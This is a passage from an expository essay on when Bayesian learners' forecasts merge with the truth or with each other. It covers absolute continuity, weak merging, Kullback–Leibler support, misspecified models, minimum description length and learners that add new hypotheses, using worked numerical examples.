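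Both observers consider every finite run of tosses possible. If 667 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the second observer has seen something he considered extremely improbable but had not ruled out. They disagree about what is possible only for infinite sequences.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to explain why lasting disagreement always takes this form. The two observers could agree that the second pays the first £5 whenever the coin lands heads, and the first pays the second £7 whenever it lands tails. The first expects to gain 2/3 × £5 − 1/3 × £7 = £1 per toss. The second also expects to gain 1/2 × £7 − 1/2 × £5 = £1 per toss. By the law of large numbers, each observer is certain that they will win an average of £1 per toss in the long run and that the other won't.

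Miller and Sanchirico prove the whole theorem with a betting argument. If two people's forecasts keep differing by at least some fixed amount, they can make an endless series of bets, each settled before the next begins, that each person is certain of winning on average. Each then gives probability zero to the other winning on average, which the other considers certain. So if they agree about what is possible, the differences between their forecasts must shrink to zero.

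A disagreement can also shrink to zero and still prevent strong merging. QuantEcon considers two observers of a series of independent measurements, each normally distributed with variance 1. One thinks every measurement has mean 0, and the other thinks the mth has mean 2/m. Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem implies that they agree on what is possible, because the squares of the gaps between these means have a finite sum. The distance between their forecasts of all remaining measurements falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.08 after 100 measurements. But if the gaps are 2/√m, the sum of their squares is infinite, and the distance stays at 1 forever, even though the observers' forecasts for the next measurement become almost identical.

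### How far the condition is necessary

Absolute continuity is sufficient for strong merging and very nearly necessary. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a version of the necessity result in 1994, and Pomatto and colleagues give another. If a learner gives every finite run of data a positive probability and its forecasts merge with Q's, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

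The reason is again that conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose an event A has probability zero under P and a positive probability under Q. If A is true, Q's probability for A approaches 1, by a standard theorem about conditioning, while P's stays at zero, so the distance between the forecasts goes to 1.

This makes the original theorem look less impressive. Miller and Sanchirico argue that we cannot independently tell from people's behaviour whether their priors satisfy absolute continuity, so assuming it amounts to assuming that they will come to agree. That seems a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict agreement. The theorem still shows which zero probabilities matter, namely those assigned to events that have positive probability under the process producing the data.

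It also relies on two assumptions about the learner. One is countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice doesn't require this rule, and Pomatto and colleagues show that some learners who break it never merge with the truth, even when absolute continuity holds. Such a learner can divide its prior between two hypotheses that give every finite run of data the same probability and differ only about infinite sequences. No data will favour either hypothesis, so the learner can't find out which is true, even though it gave both a positive prior.

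The other assumption is that the learner becomes certain of its evidence. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) considers learners who update by Jeffrey's rule, which doesn't require certainty. He extends the theorem to uncertain evidence that is "solid", but finds that opinions don't generally merge when the evidence is "fluid". Learners who avoid new zeros by treating all evidence as uncertain, as one defence of regularity proposes, may therefore lose the guarantee that they will agree.

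### Consensus or polarisation

When absolute continuity fails only in part, the outcome is surprisingly clear-cut. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, start from the fact that one can always split Q into two parts:

Q = δ × Q₁ + (1 − δ) × Q₂

Here Q₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, while Q₂ gives probability 1 to some event that has probability 0 under P. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Nielsen and Stewart assume that P gives positive probability to any finite run of data that has positive probability under Q. They prove that the distance between the forecasts goes to 0 with Q-probability δ and to 1 with Q-probability 1 − δ.

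For example, suppose a machine picks a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each with probability one third, and the learner has the priors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 from the coin table. Then δ is two thirds. If the machine picks either of the first two coins, the learner's forecasts merge with those of someone who knows how the machine works. If it picks the third, the two sets of forecasts end up as far apart as possible. The distance between them has no chance of settling at an intermediate value such as 0.6, or of fluctuating forever.

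Shared evidence can also move people's probabilities apart in the short run, even when neither person has ruled anything out. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give a claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and who agree that a coin about to be tossed is fair and unconnected with G. Both therefore give a probability of one half to the claim that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, this second claim becomes equivalent to G, so their probabilities for it move to 0.1 and 0.9. Neither has made a mistake, and more evidence about G might bring their probabilities back together.

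Nielsen and Stewart argue that we cannot simply require rational people to have absolutely continuous priors. The requirement makes no sense until someone specifies which distribution the priors should be absolutely continuous with respect to, and in large spaces no single distribution works for all of them. The condition is also a poor measure of how much two people disagree. Two people can both satisfy it if they give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but not if they give it probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.

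Earman suggested that shared decisions about what gets probability zero help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that, under this definition, the claim that members of a scientific community satisfy the condition would no longer be a factual claim about scientists. But the suggestion fits the cases where the theorem is most useful, where people already agree on a statistical model and disagree only about its parameters.

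### Learning to predict an opponent

Game theorists have made the most use of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied people who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by conditioning, and plays the best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that every player gives positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. The theorem then implies that the players learn to predict how the game will go, and Kalai and Lehrer concluded that play leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others'.

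They defended this assumption by appealing to a stronger and simpler one, that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that one can write the beliefs as

P = λ × Q + (1 − λ) × R

where Q is the true distribution, R is any other distribution, and λ is greater than zero. Every event then has a probability under P of at least λ times its probability under Q, which guarantees absolute continuity. The learner that gave the true bias a prior of one in a million had a grain of truth with λ = 0.000001.

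Miller and Sanchirico argue that this is a bigger demand than it sounds. A player can give positive probability to only countably many strategies, and a repeated game has uncountably many, so each player would have to start with a list that happened to include their opponents' strategies. Miller and Sanchirico think that if players agree this much at the start, most of the learning has already happened before they play.

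The economist John Nachbar found a further difficulty. Even if all the players start with the same list, the best responses to strategies on the list may not be on it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other is choosing at random, with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads. The best response is to work out from past rounds which side the opponent is more likely to show and choose accordingly, so neither player is choosing at random. If they break ties by a fixed rule, the game follows one definite sequence, to which both had given probability zero.

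In Nachbar's difficulty, as in Putnam's diagonal argument, predicting helps to produce something outside the predictor's list. The difficulty doesn't arise for a learner watching a coin, because the coin doesn't respond to the learner's beliefs.

### A cautious agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the idea to artificial intelligence. It describes an idealised agent that chooses actions to earn numerical rewards and is meant to avoid disasters that its designers couldn't specify in advance. The agent has a countable list of world models, each with a positive prior, and a mentor it can ask to act in its place.

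At each step the agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of the total, such as 95%. It then picks the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. If it estimates that the mentor might do much better, it may let the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true environment is among the agent's world models, all the models it keeps eventually merge with the true one. In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never asks for help.

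Their safety result concerns any event E that has not happened before and that a computer could recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is a positive number that depends on E. The product c × w is the prior probability of a particular false model, which matches the true environment except that all rewards stop once E happens. While this model is among those the agent keeps, causing E looks worthless in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

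The guarantee weakens as the prior shrinks. If c × w is one in ten million, the designers need β to be at least 0.999999999 to make the bound 99%. If the true environment has a prior of exactly zero, the guarantee disappears. Cohen and Hutter note that the mentor could act alone for the first N steps, so that the agent starts out assigning the true environment a much higher probability. This would help if the prior were tiny, but not if it were exactly zero. The designers can widen the list to include every computable environment, as in Solomonoff's prior, but then nobody can run the agent.

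### Most pairs of priors never merge

Miller and Sanchirico (1997) argue in a draft paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, that two priors picked at random almost never satisfy absolute continuity. If they are right, it is not a mild condition. They picture a prior over sequences of 0s and 1s as an infinite tree. Each point in the tree is a possible history, where the prior gives a probability that the next digit will be 1. Any way of filling in these probabilities produces a legitimate prior, so Bayes' rule doesn't force two people's probabilities to become similar further along the tree.

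Suppose we fill in one tree by tossing a coin at every point, writing 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, and then fill in a second tree the same way. At each point, the two have a 50% chance of differing by a third. Along any given path they will almost certainly differ infinitely often, so the forecasts never merge, even for the next digit alone. Miller and Sanchirico prove that this holds for many ways of drawing priors at random. It is enough that, along each path, the randomly drawn probabilities don't concentrate on particular values, or that probabilities far apart on the path are nearly independent and keep varying. In either case, with probability one, each prior gives probability 1 to something that has probability zero under the other.

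One reply is that people don't acquire priors in this way. Someone whose tree came from coin tosses would see no connection between the past and the future, and would hardly be learning. Many real learners estimate a coin's bias from the frequency of heads so far. Their forecasts cluster around the observed frequency and eventually vary little between learners. A population of such learners therefore meets neither of Miller and Sanchirico's conditions, and the forecasts of two learners with smooth priors over all the biases will merge.

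Miller and Sanchirico could accept this. They conclude that convergence depends on substantial restrictions on people's beliefs, and that economists should take these restrictions from evidence about human behaviour instead of presenting them as technicalities. This seems right. Two learners who both treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant already agree about a great deal, and they did not reach their agreement on this point by conditioning.

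### Who judges that success is almost sure?

The theorem guarantees merging "with Q-probability one", so merging may fail on a set of sequences that has probability zero under Q. If Q is the real process, this exception is harmless because those sequences have no chance of occurring. If Q is someone's opinion, the guarantee is less reassuring, because the person's certainty that the forecasts will merge comes from the same prior whose reliability is in doubt.

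Belot raised a complaint of this kind in 2013. According to *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024), Belot was criticizing a related theorem, under which a learner gives probability one to eventually finding out whether any given hypothesis about the sequence is true. He considers a learner who stays open-minded about the hypothesis that the sequence contains only finitely many 1s. Open-minded here means that, whatever the data so far, some further data would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least one half and other data would bring it below one half.

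Because of this, a sequence can keep the learner's probability from ever settling. It has 0s until the hypothesis looks likely, then 1s until it looks unlikely, and so on for ever. Belot shows that the learner fails on all but a meagre set of sequences, so failure is typical in the topological sense. Yet the learner must assign probability zero to failing. Belot thinks this makes Bayesians irrationally overconfident.

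In 1984, Brian Skyrms addressed the question of why a learner should expect to avoid the exceptional set. The probabilities in the theorem are the learner's own degrees of belief, so the learner already assigns probability one to avoiding it. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it gives an outsider no reason to trust the learner. Zaffora Blando agrees that the theorem provides no external guarantee.

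Huttegger replies to Belot that topology and probability are different branches of mathematics, and that a learner need not give a topologically large set a high probability. Zaffora Blando mentions an example that supports this reply. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the frequency of heads approaches one half with probability one, but the sequences with this property form a meagre, or topologically small, set. Anyone who based their expectations on topological size would therefore have to doubt that the frequency approaches one half.

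Adam Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, proposed making room for more modesty by giving up countable additivity, so that a learner can give its own failure a positive probability. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) object in *Deceptive Credences* that some of these learners can become ever more certain of a false hypothesis, and that they can't distinguish this from becoming certain of a true one. Admitting beforehand that this may happen neither helps the learner notice it nor changes the learner's decisions.

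Zaffora Blando instead asks how often Belot's problem comes up. If finitely many observations can settle a question, a learner that gives every finite run of data a positive probability gets the answer right on every possible sequence. It also succeeds on every sequence when it estimates a quantity that varies continuously with the data, such as a temperature whose binary digits arrive one at a time. But she shows that at every sufficiently high level of complexity, some questions have the feature Belot objects to.

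## The view that prediction can succeed with no prior weight on the truth

Absolute continuity makes a learner's forecasts of the whole infinite future accurate in the limit. A weaker condition is enough if the learner only needs to forecast the next few observations, and its forecasts can become accurate even if it gave the true hypothesis zero prior probability.

### A coin with a bias of 0.65

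Two learners in QuantEcon's simulation start out expecting heads 11% and 89% of the time. Call them the sceptic and the optimist, and suppose they watch a coin with a fixed bias of 0.65. Their priors come from the beta family, a standard choice for an unknown probability. The sceptic's prior, Beta(1, 8), has density 8(1 − p)⁷ at a bias of p, and the optimist's, Beta(8, 1), has density 8p⁷. Both densities are smooth, so each learner gives zero probability to any single bias, including 0.65.

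The coin's long-run frequency of heads will be exactly 0.65 with probability one, and both learners give this event probability zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the forecasts converge on 0.65 anyway. After n tosses with k heads, the sceptic's probability for heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). As n grows, the added constants matter less, so both forecasts approach the observed frequency k/n, which approaches 0.65. When QuantEcon simulated this coin, 64.3% of the first 600 tosses landed heads, so the sceptic's forecast was about 0.635 and the optimist's about 0.647.

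Over those 600 tosses, the total variation distance between the learners' forecasts of the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.23. This distance equals the total variation distance between their posteriors for the bias. The posteriors increasingly overlap because the gap between their centres, 7/(n + 9) after n tosses, shrinks faster than their standard deviations, which are each about 0.48/√n. After 600 tosses, the centres were 0.011 apart and the standard deviations were about 0.019. QuantEcon approximates the total variation distance as 5.85/√n, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tosses.

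Each learner's distance from someone who knows the bias stays at 1 forever, because both still give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

The learners can forecast well because 0.65 is in the support of their priors. The sceptic assigns a probability of about 0.0006 to a bias between 0.6 and 0.7, and the optimist assigns about 0.04. Conditioning can raise both probabilities because neither is zero.

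### Weak merging

Kalai and Lehrer called this more modest kind of success weak merging. Leike (2016) defines it in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on idealised learning agents. The definition uses the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner and the true process give to any event in the next d observations. The learner merges weakly with the true process if, for every fixed d, this difference goes to zero with probability one. Checking d = 1 is enough, because the probability of a run of outcomes is a product of one-step forecasts.

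Leike's example is Laplace's rule, which a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's possible biases uses to forecast the next toss. The rule merges weakly with every coin. No prior merges strongly with every coin, because such a prior would have to give positive probability to every possible long-run frequency, and a prior can do this for only countably many.

The proof of strong merging required the likelihood ratio between the truth and the learner to converge to a positive limit. For weak merging, the ratio can grow without limit, as long as the factor by which each new observation changes it approaches 1. For example, if 65% of tosses land heads, the data are about 20 times as probable under the true coin as under Laplace's rule after 600 tosses, and about 205 times as probable after 60,000.

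The logarithm of this ratio is the learner's extra log loss. The earlier limit of log₂(1/w) bits, for a truth with prior weight w, gives no guarantee when w is zero. But Laplace's rule assigns any sequence of n tosses at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any coin assigns it, so its extra loss is at most log₂(n + 1) bits. In the example, the extra loss is about 4.4 bits after 600 tosses and 7.7 bits after 60,000. Although the total grows without limit, the average per toss shrinks to zero.

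The expected total must grow without limit here, because otherwise the truth would be absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's distribution, as Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando note in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (2026). So a zero prior leads to some loss even for a learner that forecasts well, though with coins the loss is a few bits.

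Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proposed a still weaker standard, almost weak merging, which lets a learner keep making bad forecasts as long as the fraction of forecasts that are bad goes to zero. For example, suppose a sequence consists entirely of 1s, and a learner predicts 1 with certainty at every step except the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on, where it gives 1 a probability of one half. The bad forecasts never stop, but they become rare enough to meet the standard.

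Weak merging is enough for many purposes. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, points out that players who discount future payoffs in a repeated game do not need accurate beliefs about the infinite future. Weak merging is enough for them to learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Schwartz's condition

To say in general when a learner can home in on a truth with no prior weight, statisticians measure how far each hypothesis is from the truth. If P is the true distribution of one observation and Q is a hypothesis, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is

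D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. It is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with Q when P is true. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q rules out an outcome that P allows.

For a coin with a bias of 0.7 and the hypothesis that it is fair, the divergence is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119 bits.

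Over 100 tosses this adds up to about 11.9 bits, or a factor of about 3,745, the likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses in the coin table.

A truth is in the Kullback–Leibler support of a prior if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is less than ε. Both beta priors meet this condition. For instance, every bias from 0.6 to 0.7 is within 0.01 bits of 0.65, and both learners give that interval positive probability.

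Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, used this condition to improve on a 1949 theorem by Doob. Doob had proved that the posterior concentrates on the truth, except possibly when the truth belongs to a set with prior probability zero. That set can contain nearly every hypothesis. For example, a learner that is certain of one hypothesis satisfies Doob's theorem but will be wrong whenever any other hypothesis is true. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that Schwartz's theorem instead guarantees that the posterior concentrates on any truth that meets her conditions, and many modern results build on it.

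The theorem concerns independent observations from one distribution. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Hypotheses within ε of the truth fall behind it by less than about ε bits per observation. If they have a total prior probability of m, their combined weight stays above about m × 2^(−εn) times the truth's likelihood.
2. Schwartz also assumes that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood. Those hypotheses then fall behind at some definite rate of c bits per observation.
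3. Choose ε smaller than c. The odds in favour of the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood then shrink at least as fast as 2^(−(c − ε)n), apart from a constant factor.

The prior probability of the truth itself appears nowhere in this argument, so it can be zero.

One of Schwartz's examples shows what can happen without suitable tests. The observations depend on a number θ, which is at least 1 and less than 2. They are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/θ if θ is above 1, but between 0 and 1 if θ is exactly 1. Suppose θ is 1 and the learner has a uniform prior, which gives that value zero probability. Its posterior for θ concentrates near 2, because values near 2 spread the observations over a range barely longer than 0 to 1. The learner ends up with the right distribution for the next observation even though it is wrong about θ. If it had given θ = 1 a positive prior probability, it would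 have been right about θ too.

### When ordinary support is not enough

*Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* reports that when an observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the posterior finds the truth exactly when the truth is in the prior's ordinary support. With infinitely many outcomes, the posterior can miss a truth that is in the support. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth, but its posterior converged on something else. He also found a prior that gives positive probability to every open set of hypotheses, yet leads to the truth only when the truth belongs to a meagre set. This second prior gives zero probability to some Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods.

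Two distributions can give every event nearly the same probability and still be far apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence if one of them badly underestimates a rare outcome. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.001, and a hypothesis gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ but is otherwise almost exactly right. No event's probability is off by much more than 0.001, but the divergence is about 3.3 bits per observation, nearly 30 times the divergence between the coin with a bias of 0.7 and a fair one. Giving a single outcome a probability of practically zero is therefore enough to make a hypothesis fail, even if it is almost right about everything else.

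Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found failures in a more ordinary problem. A learner estimates a location, θ, from measurements that each equal θ plus a random error whose distribution is unknown. Its prior for θ is normal, and its prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a popular choice with very wide support. Even so, the posterior for θ may never settle on the true value.

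A Dirichlet process gives probability one to distributions concentrated on a list of separate values. A smooth error distribution is infinitely far from all of these in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the prior fails Schwartz's condition. In a discussion published with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron argues that the Dirichlet process is a poor choice here because its likelihood is exponentially smaller than that of any fixed distribution for independent observations.

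The learner ends up treating the errors much as if they followed its initial guess at their distribution, and that guess can be badly wrong. The blog post *The second coming of Cauchy* describes a similar example. A model assumes that the data have a Cauchy distribution, which has one peak and heavy tails, but half of the data cluster around −10 and half around 10. The posterior for the centre then has two peaks, one of which holds most of the probability, although the data are balanced around 0.

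An earlier result seems to be a problem for Cromwell's rule. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, start with a tail-free prior over distributions on the integers, a type of prior whose posterior always converges to the true distribution. They then add a single hypothesis with positive probability, and the posterior may no longer converge to the truth. Since the posterior would converge under the tail-free prior alone, the added hypothesis, which is false, must be keeping a share of it.

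A defender of Cromwell's rule can reply that the extra hypothesis does almost no harm to the learner's total log loss. If its prior is one in a million, adding it increases the loss by at most 0.0000015 bits, however much data the learner sees. The false hypothesis survives only because the tail-free part approaches the truth without ever getting decisively ahead of the false hypothesis in total log loss. This is a good defence if the learner's goal is low log loss, but the learner can still be wrong about which distribution is true.

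### When the truth is outside the support

Sometimes no hypothesis near the truth has any prior probability. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls a learner's model misspecified if no setting of its parameters exactly matches the true distribution. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that such a learner's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In the more exact statement given in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the posterior probability of any open set containing all these hypotheses goes to 1.

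This explains the results in the coin table, where the true bias was 0.7. The divergence is 0.119 bits for the fair coin and 0.489 bits for a bias of 0.3, so the evidence favors the fair coin by about 0.37 bits per toss, or 37 bits over 100 tosses. For the learner with an even prior from 0 to 0.6, the divergence is smallest at 0.6, where it is 0.031 bits.

More than one hypothesis may be closest to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.7 towards heads, with equal priors. The odds in favour of 0.7 are (7/3) to the power of heads minus tails. When heads are six ahead, the learner gives 0.7 a probability of 0.994, and when tails are six ahead, it gives 0.3 the same probability. The lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other.

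QuantEcon mentions a learner that believes nature has permanently chosen one of two distributions, when nature draws every observation from a mixture of the two. For example, a machine might pick with equal probability before each toss between a fair coin and one that lands heads 70% of the time, so heads come up 60% of the time overall. The true distribution's divergence is 0.029 bits from the fair coin and 0.033 bits from the biased one, so the learner eventually becomes certain that the machine always uses the fair coin.

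Whether such errors matter depends on what the learner does with its forecasts. A learner that settles just below 0.6 when the true bias is 0.7 will guess heads every time and be right 70% of the time, as would someone who knew the bias. Leike makes the same point with a true bias of 1/3 and a learner certain of 1/4. But if the first learner sells tickets for 65p each that pay £1 on heads, it expects to gain about 5p per ticket and loses 5p on average.

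Berk's result also has limits. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to much larger families of hypotheses, but under extra conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two examples in which having the closest hypothesis in the prior's Kullback–Leibler support isn't enough for the posterior to concentrate near it. If a learner's actions affect what it observes, they can also affect which hypothesis is closest.

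### Which processes can a learner learn to predict?

Laplace's rule learns to predict coins with uncountably many possible biases, and Noguchi works out how far this kind of success extends. He uses conditioning rules, which sort all possible histories into a finite number of classes. Consider a process that produces L with probability 1/3 after an L and 2/3 after an R. Its next-step probabilities depend only on the last outcome, so a rule with two classes captures it.

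Noguchi proves that some prior merges weakly with every process in a set if and only if a countable list of conditioning rules covers the set. A conditioning rule sorts histories into classes. A list covers a process if, for any desired accuracy, it has a rule such that histories in the same class eventually have the same next-step probabilities to that accuracy. Coins with a fixed bias need only one rule, which puts all histories in a single class. The list can also include a rule that sorts histories by the last outcome, another that sorts them by the last two, and so on. One prior can therefore learn every process whose next-step probabilities depend only on a fixed number of recent outcomes, whatever that number is.

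The learner he constructs starts with broad classes and forecasts the next outcome from the frequencies it has seen in the current class. Once it has enough observations in a class, it divides the class into finer ones, using the earlier observations as a starting sample. It keeps dividing, so it eventually reaches every rule on the list. Before each division, it waits long enough that the chance of later bad forecasts is very small.

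No prior can do better. For any learner, we can group together the histories after which it makes nearly the same forecast. Repeating this at finer levels of accuracy gives a countable list of rules. If the learner's forecasts converge on the true probabilities, those rules must eventually capture the true process too, so the learner can't predict any process outside its list. No list covers every process, because Putnam's construction produces, for any given learner, a sequence that the learner fails to predict.

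Strong merging seems to be far more restrictive. Leike reports a theorem by Daniil Ryabko that if some prior merges strongly with every process in a set, then so does a mixture of only countably many processes from that set. Noguchi conjectures that the sets a prior can merge with strongly are generally much smaller than those it can merge with weakly. How large the sets for weak merging can be depends on the measure of size and is partly an open question.

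Noguchi's result is also relevant to Nachbar's problem, where players' best responses fall outside the strategies they can learn to predict. This happens for every countable list of conditioning rules. But Noguchi reports constructing priors that still lead players to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any repeated game where they see each other's moves, as long as they respond smoothly and approximately optimally to their forecasts.

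### Forecasting with one hypothesis at a time

A Bayesian learner averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses. A learner that follows the minimum description length principle, or MDL, uses only one at a time. For data x, it chooses the hypothesis Q that minimises

K(Q) − log₂ Q(x),

where K(Q) is the number of bits needed to describe Q, and the other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data with Q's help.

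An MDL learner can give probability zero to an outcome that may well happen next. Suppose it considers only "always heads" and "the coin is fair", each described in one bit. After three heads, the hypothesis and data together take 1 bit under "always heads" and 4 bits under "the coin is fair", so the learner chooses "always heads" and gives tails probability zero. Leike notes that MDL therefore lacks local absolute continuity, which requires a learner to give positive probability to every finite run of data that has positive probability in reality.

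If tails comes up, a learner that had only its latest forecast to condition on would be stuck. The MDL learner can recover because the zero probability was only in its forecast, and the fair coin was still on its list of hypotheses. It scores every hypothesis on the list against all the data. "Always heads" now has an infinite description length, so the learner switches to the fair coin.

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proves that if the true process is on any countable list of hypotheses the learner uses, MDL's forecasts converge in total variation to the true probabilities, with probability one. This holds even if the learner switches between hypotheses forever, as it may between a coin with a fixed bias and one whose bias converges to the same value while swinging above and below it.

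MDL can take much longer than Bayesian averaging. If the hypotheses are all fixed sequences and the truth is the 1,000th on the list, MDL can make up to 999 mistakes, because it may have to eliminate the earlier hypotheses one at a time. A Bayesian learner that predicts by weighted majority, with prior weights proportional to 1/i² for the ith hypothesis, makes at most about 20, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

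Hutter considers it an exaggeration to say that minimum description length (MDL), unlike Bayesian methods, can be used when the truth isn't on the list of hypotheses. MDL can be run in that case, but he thinks it predicts well only if the truth is at least close to some hypothesis on the list, and similar results hold for Bayesian learners.

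## The view that a rational learner may add hypotheses it had left out

Minimum description length lets a learner recover from a forecast of zero, but only by switching to another hypothesis already on its list. Scientists sometimes adopt a hypothesis that nobody had considered before. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had no opinion about special relativity because nobody had formulated it. In philosophy, the problem of new theories is the question of how a Bayesian could come to believe such a theory.

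A standard Bayesian learner cannot add hypotheses it had left out. Its priors for the listed hypotheses sum to one, so any other hypothesis has probability zero, and conditioning never changes that.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She thinks a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she started with equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives would be surprising even from a careless kitchen, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever was in the food.

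Her new hypothesis seems reasonable, and the five results seem to support it. But the inspector had conditioned on those results before she thought of the hypothesis, and conditioning on them again changes nothing. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, now known as the problem of old evidence, in 1980.

### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested that a learner should work with a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses and add others as people think of them. To leave room for these, the learner includes a catch-all hypothesis that none of the hypotheses formulated so far is true.

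The catch-all is a problem because it makes no predictions. "The strips are contaminated" gives five positive tests a probability of 1, but "something else is going on" doesn't give them any particular probability. Without a likelihood for the catch-all, the learner can't calculate the overall probability of the data, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways around this, which they call vocal and silent open-minded Bayesianism. The vocal learner treats the catch-all's prior, τ, and its likelihood as unknowns, and the listed hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the learner takes its prior out of τ and leaves the rest for a smaller catch-all. The posteriors contain unknowns, so they have no numerical values, but the unknowns cancel out of the ratio between the posteriors of any two listed hypotheses. If the inspector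 gives her three hypotheses equal priors after the fact, contaminated strips are 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she gave contamination only a thousandth of the three hypotheses' combined prior, it would have about 0.86 of their combined posterior.

On this account, the new hypothesis never had a probability of zero. It was part of the catch-all hypothesis, and the learner had not yet given it a probability of its own.

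The silent learner doesn't specify a prior for the catch-all. It treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on its current list. To add a hypothesis, it chooses a posterior p for the new one and multiplies all the others by 1 − p. Suppose hypotheses A and B have posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner adds a third with a posterior of 0.2. Then A falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and B falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The three posteriors sum to one, and A is still 7/3 times as probable as B.

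The silent rule does not determine the 0.2. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that this leaves the learner so much freedom that the old evidence may have no effect. They therefore recommend a hybrid in which the learner is usually silent but, when a new hypothesis arrives, gives it a prior taken from the catch-all and calculates its posterior from all the data so far.

Earman objected in 1992 that if new theories draw their priors from a catch-all, less and less is left for later ones, until a new theory gets almost no prior probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that the catch-all can't run out while its prior probability, τ, has no definite value. But that also leaves no limit on how much probability new theories can take, which is the more serious problem.

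### When new hypotheses never stop coming

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, ask whether an open-minded learner will converge on the truth once someone has added the true hypothesis to its list. It will if the additions eventually stop, because the learner is then an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on its list, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. But whoever proposes the hypotheses doesn't know which one is true, and so doesn't know when to stop.

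A simple example shows how the silent learner can fail. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner has the right hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes that the next toss is certain to land tails, and the learner gives each of these proposals a posterior of 0.2. Even if all its remaining weight is on the right hypothesis, its forecast for tails is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, when it should be 0.1. The learner makes this mistake infinitely often, so its forecasts never converge.

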